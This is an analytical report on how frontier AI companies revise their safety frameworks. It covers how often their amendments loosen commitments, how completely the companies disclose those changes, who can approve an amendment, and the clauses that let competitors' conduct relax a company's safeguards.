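Meta, by contrast, has added specific measures. In 2025, it wrote that the science of evaluation was "not sufficiently robust" to provide definitive measures of how much a model helps an attacker. Fourteen months later, it published the test scores described above. It also uses Google DeepMind's phrase about progress accelerating from historical rates, but adds a way to measure it. A model would have to reach the top of at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields, such as mathematics and science, within six months of each benchmark's release. Google DeepMind could have replaced "2x" with a measure of this kind.

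There is less evidence that companies are replacing named bodies with generic descriptions. Google DeepMind's councils are the clearest example, and OpenAI's framework also no longer mentions its Preparedness team. Meta again did the opposite, replacing "a leadership team" with its Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk. Naming a body makes it easier for outsiders to notice if the company abolishes it or takes away its role.

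Companies often add new risk domains too, although Anthropic and OpenAI also removed some old ones. A company often adds a domain before it has firm rules for it, and labels it something such as "exploratory" or "emerging". These domains commit the company to very little at first, but the commitments can become more demanding. Google DeepMind took fourteen months to turn its exploratory section on models that undermine human control into a threshold with required risk assessments.

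## Do revisions mostly loosen commitments, and do the companies say so?

Zhu found that developers loosened existing commitments about three times as often as they tightened them, and that their own accounts clearly identified only about a third of all material changes. Zhu was the first to systematically measure how completely developers report their revisions. The evidence that companies report loosening less clearly than tightening is weaker, because most of it comes from one company.

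### How Zhu measured silence

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions of safety frameworks from seven developers. For each commitment in the older text, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched the newer text for commitments that were not in the older one. This produced 710 entries.

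For every material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn if they read only the developer's own account of the revision. There were three possible answers.

| Code | What the reader learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Which commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta's change log gives both the old response to a High rating, "Do not release", and the new one |
| Partly announced | Which commitment or group of commitments changed, but not how | Microsoft reported "adjusting" how often it reviews its framework, without saying that it would do so less often |
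| Silent | Nothing specific enough to find the change | OpenAI listed twelve changes, but not its weaker promise on access for outside researchers and governments |

"Silent" describes the public record, not the developer's motive. A developer can announce several changes together if it says whether they loosen or tighten its commitments and is specific enough for a reader to find them. General remarks about "refined processes" don't count as announcements.

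Zhu calculated two rates, which differ in how they treat partly announced changes:

- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI announced 18 of the 42 material changes in its April 2025 revision, partly announced 14 and made 10 silently. The share of unannounced changes is 57% under the strict rate, which includes the partly announced ones, and 24% under the lenient rate, which leaves them out.

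Even the "announced" category can include changes that were not clearly disclosed. One example in Zhu's coding rules is the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release. In its change log, OpenAI wrote that it would "clarify our focus on marginal risk" and outline its approach to "maintaining responsible safeguards" in that situation. A reader could easily miss that OpenAI had given itself permission to lower them. Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions by hand in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete.

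### Most changes to existing commitments loosened them

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%, 95% confidence interval 70% to 80%) loosened the commitment. Of the 536 commitments in the older texts, developers loosened 43%, tightened 14%, and left 43% materially unchanged.

The table gives the results for each revision. The loosening share leaves out new commitments, which have a column of their own.

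| Revision | Loosening share | New commitments | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | 82% | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 93% | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI 2 | 94% | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 74% | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 38% | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 2 | 46% | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft February 2026 | 69% | 8 | 86% | 62% |
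| Naver 2.0 | 73% | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI second draft | 1 of 1 | 0 | No account | No account |
| xAI August 2025 | 63% | 7 | No account | No account |
| xAI December 2025 | 1 of 4 | 5 | No account | No account |
| xAI June 2026 | 71% | 10 | No account | No account |

In nine of the twelve revisions, most changes to existing commitments loosened them. The exceptions were Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2, and xAI's December 2025 text, which altered only four existing commitments. No single company explains the overall result, since the share of changes that loosened commitments is between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out. Zhu's rule for mixed changes doesn't explain it either, since the share is still 70% without those changes.

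New commitments matter more. Zhu found 173 of them, and if each counted as a tightening, loosenings would make up 230 of 479 changes, or 48%. Meta wrote a third of the new commitments, and without Meta the figure would be 55%. But counting every new commitment as a tightening favors the developers too much, because a new commitment can be as weak as "we may consider". The 75% figure is relevant to someone who relied on an old promise, while someone who wants to know whether a framework requires more or less overall also needs to consider the new commitments.

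Both figures also give trivial and grave changes the same weight, so they cannot show when one important addition outweighs many small losses. OpenAI's revision loosened 30 of the 32 commitments it altered, the highest share of any revision that altered more than one. OpenAI nevertheless announced it as bringing "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, though critical, also judged the new text clearly better overall, partly because it dealt more seriously with misaligned models inside the company.

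### A second comparison of versions

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could see how the changes affected the scores.

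They listed two kinds of change at xAI and five at Google DeepMind, all of which lowered at least one score. For example, in February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately", but in August it wrote only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety cases in response to red-teaming and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also removed a list of the evidence it would use to monitor released models, such as incidents of misuse.

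Stelling and colleagues concluded that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification. This claim is more modest than Zhu's and suits their comparison, which covers two revisions and lists only changes that lowered a score, whereas Zhu also found ten tightenings in xAI's August text. The two studies are not fully independent, because Zhu used some examples from the earlier comparison to guide the coding. That comparison does show that human readers had already judged several of the same passages to be weaker.

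### What the accounts leave out

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, roughly a third were announced, a third partly announced and a third silent. The lenient reading counts only the last group as silent, which gives 118 changes, or 30% (95% confidence interval 26% to 35%). The strict reading also counts the partly announced changes, which gives 252, or 64% (59% to 69%).

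Zhu collected nearly every public revision rather than a sample, so these intervals show how much the rates might have varied if the same companies, with the same habits, had made a somewhat different set of changes. They don't account for revisions the study missed or mistakes in the coding.

The rates exclude xAI, which published no account of its 88 material changes. Counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. Excluding xAI is reasonable for measuring how complete the published accounts are, but it makes developers as a group look more open than they were.

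The rates also depend on how finely one divides a framework. If a changelog had one vague line about reporting duties, and Zhu split those duties into three commitments, three changes would lack a clear announcement instead of one. Zhu therefore also counted whole sections, treating a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. This lowered the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Counting commitments suits a reader who cares about one particular promise, while counting sections suits someone who wants to know which parts of a framework to reread.

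Developers were least clear about changes to governance, such as who makes decisions and who receives reports. On the strict reading, 78% of these changes were silent, compared with 46% of changes to which dangers a company tests for. Zhu did not test the differences between topics and drew no conclusions from them.

### Why longer accounts were not clearly more complete

Longer accounts of a revision tended only weakly to be more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to 14,274 words, yet 67% of the changes were silent on the strict reading. The rate was lower, at 48%, for Google DeepMind's version 3.1, which the company described in 358 words. Microsoft's account was 291 words long and had the highest rate, at 86%. Across the eight revisions, the correlation between an account's length and its strict rate was −0.24, where −1 would mean that longer accounts were always more complete.

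A long announcement helps little if it gives the reasons for the changes but doesn't list them. Anthropic introduced its announcement of version 3.0 as a discussion of "some of the thinking behind the changes", but Zhu found that it did not mention several specific losses. Anthropic dropped its promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than ASL-2. It also moved commitments on security audits to its compliance document, without saying in the announcement where they had gone.

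Stelling and colleagues used the same revision as an example of a company explaining itself well, citing its "extensive public reasoning". Both assessments are fair, because Anthropic explained in the announcement why it had changed its approach, but not which promises had changed.

The number of separate items in an account seemed to matter more than its length, with a correlation of −0.58. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list each material change. But eight revisions are too few to rule out chance, and the correlation nearly disappears (−0.13) if one uses the number of items per change instead. Accounts in list form also had a lower strict rate than prose accounts, at 61% against 70%. Zhu tested this difference by trying all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight accounts as prose. In 13% of them, the gap was at least as large as the real one, so the form may have made no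 difference.

### What the redline test showed

Zhu gives any revision with a redline a rate of zero, assuming that the redline marks every change to the text. To check this, Zhu traced one such revision in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's RSP. Of the 61 commitments, Anthropic left 56 unchanged, weakened four, and added one. The redline marked all five changes.

Zhu then repeated the assessment without the redline, using only the entry on Anthropic's website and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). Two of the five changes now counted as silent on the strict reading, and one on the lenient reading. The changelog listed a change to how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports, but not its direction. Neither text listed a change to the comparison that determines when a Risk Report must cover an internal model.

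The test shows that a redline can reveal changes that a careful company leaves out of its summary, even when the revision is small. It doesn't show that redlines and summaries should be judged on the same scale. The strict reading requires the developer to convey the direction of a change in the other accounts, but not in a redline, because readers can compare the old and new wording and work out the direction themselves. For a rewrite as large as version 3.0, a redline would mark nearly everything, and readers would take much longer to find the important changes.

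### How reliable the coding is

Claude Fable 5.1, a model made by Anthropic, helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and correcting one. The same model repeated the full coding three times. Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes, and compared the results with another round of coding by fresh copies of the model that could not see the earlier answers.

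Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both models scored at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and whether it was a loosening or a tightening. They scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

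Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework removed a promise to delete the weights of a model the company could not protect. When Anthropic announced that version, it did not mention deletion, but it did explain that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu first coded the removal as partly announced and later as announced, and either choice is defensible.

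The strict rate fell only slightly during this process, from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu recoded many silent changes as partly announced. This drop is much larger than the uncertainty implied by the published interval of 26% to 35%, so the 64% deserves more confidence than the 30%.

People might also disagree where the Claude models agreed. For example, Mowshowitz considered OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds "essentially unchanged" in version 2, although the Critical one had become easier to reach. Zhu, the only human coder, also wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result, and settled the disputes. Zhu's first corrections mostly went against the hypothesis, moving changes from silent to partly announced, but this doesn't replace a second human coder. Zhu has published the sample so that others can code it.

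Using Claude to judge Anthropic's policy could also have biased the results, though they show no obvious favouritism. The loosening share was 88% for Anthropic's two revisions and 67% for everyone else's, while the strict rates were similar, at 62% and 66%. Bias is still possible, because nobody knows what figures an independent human coder would have reached for Anthropic.

### Do companies report loosening less clearly?

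On the strict reading, 130 of 187 loosenings (70%) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 tightenings (52%). If the changes were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.022). But the company explains all the changes in a revision in the same account, so the test overstates the certainty. Loosenings were silent more often than tightenings in seven of the eight revisions, though by only two percentage points in Anthropic's version 3.0. The exception was Anthropic's version 2.0, where the company was clearer about loosening than about tightening.

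The gap almost disappears on the lenient reading, which counts 33% of loosenings and 30% of tightenings as silent. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention the subject of a loosening as that of a tightening, but they were less likely to make clear which way the commitment had moved when they loosened it.

Much of the gap on the strict reading comes from Google DeepMind. In its two revisions, all 23 loosenings were silent on that reading, but only 6 of the 17 tightenings were. Its announcement of version 3.0, for example, described the capability levels as "sharpened", although one of them had lost its only number. Among the other companies, 65% of loosenings and 59% of tightenings were silent, so without Google DeepMind the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 6. Zhu tested whether the overall loosening share depended on any one company, but did not report the same test for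 this gap. There is fairly good evidence of a pattern at Google DeepMind, but only weak evidence of a habit across the industry.

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each specialist sees only their own part of the work, so nobody sees how small departures add up. In a framework revision, the people who write the changelog would record the themes they had in mind and miss individual commitments that changed. This would make accounts of the changes incomplete, but it gives no reason for them to be less clear about loosening than about tightening.

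The second explanation is decoupling, which Zhu takes from John Meyer, Brian Rowan and Nils Brunsson. They describe organisations that show outsiders a formal structure that doesn't match what they do. Such an organisation would tend to publicise the commitments it adds and say less about those it loosens.

Zhu thinks that structural secrecy fits the many partly announced changes and that decoupling fits the gap between loosenings and tightenings. The first match is more convincing, because developers described a third of all changes only by theme, while the gap is small outside Google DeepMind. Companies were also open about some of their most embarrassing changes, including Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment and OpenAI's removal of persuasion, though readers would probably have noticed these anyway.

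A gap might also have a more innocent cause. Zhu points out that the people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures. A team that spent months designing a safeguard will probably remember to mention it, while there may be no one to report a weaker verb in an old paragraph. To tell these explanations apart, readers would need to know who wrote each account and which changes they knew about, and the companies have not published that.

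## Who can approve a change, and what can be relaxed without one?

At Anthropic, the board of directors must approve any change to the RSP. At OpenAI, the chief executive can approve a change to the Preparedness Framework, and the board can reverse that decision. Google DeepMind promises only that "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review an update. None of the three requires more approval to loosen a commitment than to tighten one. All three can also relax their commitments in some situations without changing the text, often because of what their rivals are doing.

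### The amendment clauses

| Framework | Who proposes | Who approves | Who is only consulted | When the public hears | Extra steps for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Not stated | Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Before the change is implemented | Only in an "extreme emergency" |
| Anthropic 3.4 (2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust | "prior to or on its effective date" | None |
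| OpenAI beta (2023) | Preparedness team or any other team | Chief executive or a delegate; board may reverse | Safety Advisory Group | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI 2 (2025) | Not stated | Chief executive or a delegate; board may reverse | Safety Advisory Group | Not stated | None |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (2026) | Not stated | Unnamed bodies "reviewed" the update | Not stated | Not stated | None |

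OpenAI handles amendments the same way it handles decisions about individual models. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or a delegate decides. The chief executive or delegate can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". They appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

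This process was somewhat stricter in OpenAI's first text, the beta. A team that wanted a change had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. OpenAI also had to consult the board about appointments to the advisory group and send the board documentation without being asked. Version 2 contains none of these three duties. The written summary was probably the most useful, because it made staff record the arguments against a change, though OpenAI had promised only internal access to such documents.

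Google DeepMind must review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it. In the review, the company assesses whether the framework is adequate and whether it is being followed, and may then update its risk domains, thresholds, tests or safeguards. The company doesn't say whether the bodies that review the new version can reject it.

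Microsoft and Meta also promise yearly reviews, but scheduling a review doesn't establish who can approve a change. In its first framework, Microsoft said its Chief Responsible AI Officer would review updates before the company adopted them, and promised to publish them upon adoption "where appropriate". Meta now names the two officers responsible for decisions about models, which is not the same as naming who can change the framework.

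The missing notice rules are less serious than they look in the table. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI agreed in Seoul to tell the public about changes and give reasons, and some of them now have legal duties as well. But the Seoul commitments set no notice period, and neither does Anthropic's clause, so Anthropic can publish a new version and start following it the same day.

### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

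Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The Board must then approve them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic (2026) describes as an independent body meant to help the company achieve its public benefit mission.

The board has to consult the trustees, but it can approve an amendment they oppose. The Trust has more influence over who sits on the board. Under the plan Anthropic announced in 2023, the Trust would eventually elect a majority of the directors. This could matter a great deal in the long run, since directors elected by the Trust may be reluctant to overrule it. But electing directors is a slow way to stop a particular amendment, and Anthropic issued five new versions of its framework in the first seven months of 2026.

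The division of roles has hardly changed since 2023, when the policy required board approval after consultation with the Trust. The notice rule is slightly weaker. Anthropic originally promised to record any update in the document before implementing it, but now it can publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

The 2023 policy also contained an emergency exception, the only place where Anthropic set a separate procedure for loosening its restrictions. Anthropic could imagine loosening them substantially if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help prevent the catastrophe. It would do this only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

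Version 2.0 replaced this with the footnote about rivals, which was much easier to invoke. Anthropic could use it if a single developer without equivalent safeguards posed a serious risk to the world, provided Anthropic also acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.4 has no emergency exception and covers rivals in the main text and an appendix.

### What version 3.2 gave the Trust

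According to Anthropic's policy page, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power in April 2026 to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, as well as a right to regular briefings. The review can cover all or part of a report, and it can be public or private. If the trustees ask for a private review, outsiders may never learn what the reviewer concluded.

Anthropic's current policy gives the Trust two further powers over Risk Reports. The trustees can judge on their own that a report is "significantly redacted", which makes an external review compulsory if the report covers a highly capable model. They can also block a decision to go ahead if Anthropic's case for it depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, because both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the report. Normally the chief executive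 and the RSO approve it, and the board and the Trust receive it afterwards.

None of these powers covers amendments, and the board can amend the document that grants them. Suppose Anthropic's executives wanted to release a model because rival models were just as dangerous, but the Trust refused to approve the report. Anthropic could not release the model under version 3.4. But the board could consult the Trust and, despite its objections, approve a version 3.5 that no longer required the Trust's approval. Anthropic would have to publish that version and record the change, so the public would at least know about it.

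### What is known about past approvals

Anthropic said in 2023 that its board had formally approved the first RSP. Beyond that, the public record mostly shows which body was supposed to approve a change, not how that body decided. The changelog in Anthropic's version 3.4 covers all eight revisions and gives reasons for many of the changes, but it includes no votes, dissents or advice from the Trust. It doesn't show whether the trustees supported dropping the pause commitment, or whether they asked for the powers they received two months later.

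Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a public commentary from the Trust. But the amendment clause doesn't require the Trust or the company to publish the trustees' advice on a particular change.

The yearly outside check on Anthropic's procedures could also help, since the reviewer could presumably ask for evidence that the board voted on each amendment and consulted the Trust beforehand. However, the policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the findings.

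In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI describes the roles of the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee, but does not say what the group recommended about that version or whether the committee reviewed it. Google DeepMind lists the changes in version 3.1 of its framework without naming the bodies that considered them.

### The power to interpret

An amendment clause governs only changes to a framework's text. Where the text is unclear, someone has to decide what it requires, and that decision usually doesn't need board approval.

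At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO)'s duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same person proposes amendments, approves decisions about models, oversees the policy's implementation and receives reports of possible breaches. As a partial check, staff can report a breach to someone else, and a report about the RSO must go to at least one board member. But the RSO has no general duty to publish interpretations of the policy or tell the board about them.

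Anthropic has disclosed one case in which it interpreted its policy instead of amending it. In October 2024, it reported that it had replaced the sample tasks in its autonomy test without revising the policy, although an ambiguity in the text "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update". It believed the new tasks made a better test. It had also finished a round of testing three days after the three-month deadline, and said an ambiguous definition of the interval had caused part of the confusion. Both lapses look minor, and the first may have improved safety. Still, Anthropic resolved the doubt in its own favour, and the public found out only when the company chose to review its first year under the policy.

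Anthropic has handled other ambiguities by amending the text. Version 3.0 of its policy set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which probably makes the threshold harder to reach, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its results. A footnote in the current policy gives an example. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the effective increase is 9-fold (3 × 3). Twice that rate means two normal years of progress in one, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

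Anthropic also decided in version 3.4 that the same threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors, such as a shortage of computing power, slow it down by as much. The company wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and an unchanged overall pace gives no strong reason to expect that. The decision has wide effects because crossing this threshold makes a model "highly capable", and several of Anthropic's other duties apply only to such models. If the RSO had settled either point privately, outsiders might not have known which meaning the company was using.

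OpenAI gives similar powers to its Safety Advisory Group, which decides in unclear cases whether the framework covers a model. The group also decides whether a model has reached a threshold, using "holistic judgment" as well as test scores. OpenAI must publish its reasoning for major deployments, so readers may see some of these judgments after release.

### Substitute safeguards and movable alarms

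Companies can also replace a specific requirement with something they consider equivalent. For example, from version 2.0 until version 3.0, Anthropic allowed interim measures, which it promised would bring the interim risk down to "acceptable levels". This condition was demanding on paper, but the chief executive and the RSO judged whether the substitute was good enough, and they might also have wanted to keep to the schedule. Anthropic had a general duty to publish key material about its evaluations and deployments, with sensitive information removed, but that material might not have revealed the substitution.

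Under the current RSP, Anthropic must keep its practices in line with what it describes in a Risk Report "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It must also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The reporting duty covers temporary lapses too, but the company usually reports changes and lapses in the next Risk Report, which may appear up to six months later. Anthropic must also discuss changes to the Frontier Safety Roadmap in a Risk Report, but the RSP doesn't require the board to approve them.

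Google DeepMind's framework leaves out some of the numbers that trigger action. The company sets "alert thresholds" a little below its critical capability levels to give itself time to prepare. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If they conclude that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include "updating the alert threshold", so the company can change a threshold after a model has reached it.

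There are good reasons to allow this. A test may turn out to be easier than its designers thought, and a threshold that is triggered too early wastes effort and leads people to ignore it. But outsiders can't tell whether a company changed a threshold because it was badly placed or because it was inconvenient, since the framework doesn't require the company to publish either the old threshold or the new one.

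### When a rival's conduct lowers the bar

Each of the three companies has at least one provision under which it may do less because of its competitors.

| Provision | When it applies | What limits it | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: adjusting safeguards | A rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | No meaningful increase in overall risk; OpenAI stays more protective than the rival | OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and share supporting information |
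| Google DeepMind: deployment | Similar public models have few safeguards | The remaining risk must be "acceptable" | None required |
| Google DeepMind: security | Its security at least matches that of similar models | Security must be "adequate" | None required |
| Anthropic: marginal risk | Industry-wide risk is high, and rivals' models are part of the case for going ahead | Board and Trust must approve if the argument plays "a major role" | Analysis in the Risk Report, possibly redacted |
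| Anthropic: no duty to delay | Anthropic lacks good evidence that it leads or that its rivals are safe | The rest of the policy | No specific duty |

OpenAI's provision has the clearest conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a dangerous model if a rival had already released a similar one, but the provision also requires OpenAI to "rigorously confirm" that the rival acted without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its requirements only in the capability area concerned, such as cybersecurity.

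The requirement to stay "more protective" than the rival is weaker than it sounds, because the rival's safeguards set the minimum. If the other company has almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met.

OpenAI may also have a way around the conditions. A separate part of the framework lists what the Safety Advisory Group considers when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient for any deployment. The list includes "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models from other companies that have crossed the same thresholds. Nothing there requires a public acknowledgement. OpenAI may not intend this, but the text allows it to accept weaker safeguards as sufficient, partly because of a rival's model, without formally adjusting its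 requirements.

Google DeepMind requires less. When it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own deployment probably adds little risk. This can be true of a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others' models to justify its own, and nobody counts the risk they create together. The framework doesn't require Google DeepMind to tell the public when it has relied on this argument.

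Google DeepMind's security provision is even looser. The company can accept less than the recommended level of protection for a model's weights if it matches the protection that others give to similar models, whereas OpenAI has to be more protective than a careless rival. For a model that could fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google, Google DeepMind recommends a very high level of security but stresses that the whole field must adopt it.

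Anthropic's rule on marginal risk has two steps. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own are creating a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead "based partly" on how its models compare with others, its Risk Report must cover four further subjects:

- what the company knows about its rivals' models and safeguards
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
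- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Approval from the board and the Trust is required only if the argument plays "a major role". Anthropic doesn't say who decides whether the role is major or only partial. Readers of the Risk Report could dispute that judgment, but GovAI points out that these reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

Under Anthropic's appendix on competitors, a rival's conduct can create a duty as well as end one. The company must delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving highly capable models. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second,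 there is "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make the same argument. Anthropic must then wait until, as far as it can tell, its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A third commitment applies when a rival introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but it doesn't have to delay anything.

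Neither duty to delay covers what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which some developers are careful and others are not. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and one rival has excellent safeguards while the other has poor ones. The first duty doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly in the lead. The second doesn't apply either, because it takes effect only if all the competitors are safe.

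Anthropic also has no obligation to delay when it is unsure about its rivals. The policy requires a delay only if the evidence about them is clear or strong, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information. Under version 2.0, by contrast, doubt about a model's abilities led to stronger safeguards. The policy also doesn't specifically require Anthropic to announce when one of these situations begins or ends, so the company could end a required delay because it believed a rival had caught up, and the public might learn of this only from a later Risk Report.

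The RSP did not require Anthropic's release pause of November 2026 either, so the company can end that pause without an amendment.

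## Are commitments loosened when they are about to bind?

Companies sometimes loosen commitments that are about to bind. The clearest example is version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic first had to meet it. Anthropic also redefined its threshold for automated AI research three times in 2026 as its models approached it. But no public evidence shows that a company changed a rule to release a particular model. In several cases, a company let a threshold take effect or slowed down when its framework did not require it.

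### What timing can show

Critics sometimes point out that a company revised its framework shortly before releasing a model. This timing is weak evidence by itself, because developers release models so often that some revisions will come shortly before a release by chance.

Suppose a company releases a major model every 60 days and revises its framework on dates unrelated to its releases. The chance that a given revision falls in the 14 days before a release is 14 ÷ 60, or about 23%. Anthropic has revised its RSP eight times. Under these assumptions, the chance that at least one of eight revisions falls in the 14 days before a release is 1 − 0.77⁸, or about 88%, and on average about two would.

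Counting the two weeks after a release as well as the two weeks before doubles the window. Each revision then has a 47% chance of falling in that window, and the chance that at least one of eight does is more than 99%. These figures are only illustrative, since real releases come in clusters, but they show that anyone who searches a company's history for suspicious dates will probably find one.

The date of a revision matters only if the old clause would have constrained what the company was about to do. If a company drops a promise to pause training a week before it releases a model it has already trained, the change doesn't affect that release. Dropping a promise to test new models before release might affect it. How much the company would have lost by keeping the promise also matters, as does whether its explanation accounts for the timing. If the reason for a change was just as good a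 year earlier, the prospect of having to keep the promise probably influenced the decision.

Even then, the motive remains unclear. People read a rule most carefully when they are about to apply it, so they tend to discover its faults just as it becomes inconvenient. An honest company and an evasive one could therefore make the same amendment at the same time. A fair test also has to include the occasions when a company kept to its rule, because a list of loosened clauses can only support the suspicion that companies loosen commitments when they are about to bind.

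### The missed deadline of 2024

In version 1.0 of its RSP, Anthropic promised to test its models every three months. It finished its last round of tests under that schedule three days late, and in version 2.0 it extended the interval to six months.

Anthropic itself disclosed the delay and three other lapses in its first year under the policy. The table shows how it dealt with each.

| Lapse | Anthropic's response |
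|---|---|
| It finished testing three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the sample tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy | Stopped prescribing tests in the policy |
| Some tests left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers | Began to track such gaps systematically |
| Tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin | Replaced the margin with informal estimates |

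In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the policy so that the same conduct would comply in future. In the fourth, the case of the missing techniques, it mainly changed its own practice. Anthropic concluded from the review that its policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better way to track its compliance.

Anthropic explained that the extra three days had let its teams improve their methods, and that the three-month schedule had made them prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. This explanation is plausible, and the company kept its other trigger for testing, a fourfold increase in effective compute, so a much more capable model would still have needed testing sooner. But a three-day overrun doesn't warrant adding three months to the testing schedule.

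Anthropic therefore loosened this commitment after it had proved inconvenient. The old rule required the next round by mid-January 2025, so the change also removed an approaching deadline. There is no sign that the deadline was holding up a release.

### Two amendments before the first ASL-3 model

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had amended the RSP twice in the previous two months, and both amendments concerned rules that applied to this step.

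The first RSP committed Anthropic to preparing one safety level ahead, so it had to define the evaluations for ASL-4 by the time it developed an ASL-3 model. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March. The company explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so preparing for them level by level would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

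Anthropic had done part of the work it originally promised by defining what would take a model beyond ASL-3. Version 2.1 added one threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop weapons, and another for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, the company still planned to describe the ASL-4 safeguards in "a future update".

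When Claude Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had discussed the change in a redline linked from its version history page, but had not highlighted it on the page. There, Anthropic mentions the new promise to reconsider its thresholds but not the old promise it replaced.

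The timing counts against Anthropic. The old promise would have applied to Claude Opus 4, which the company was probably already developing. Dropping the promise saved some work, but that work was preparation for later models, so the amendment did not weaken the safeguards on the model Anthropic was about to release.

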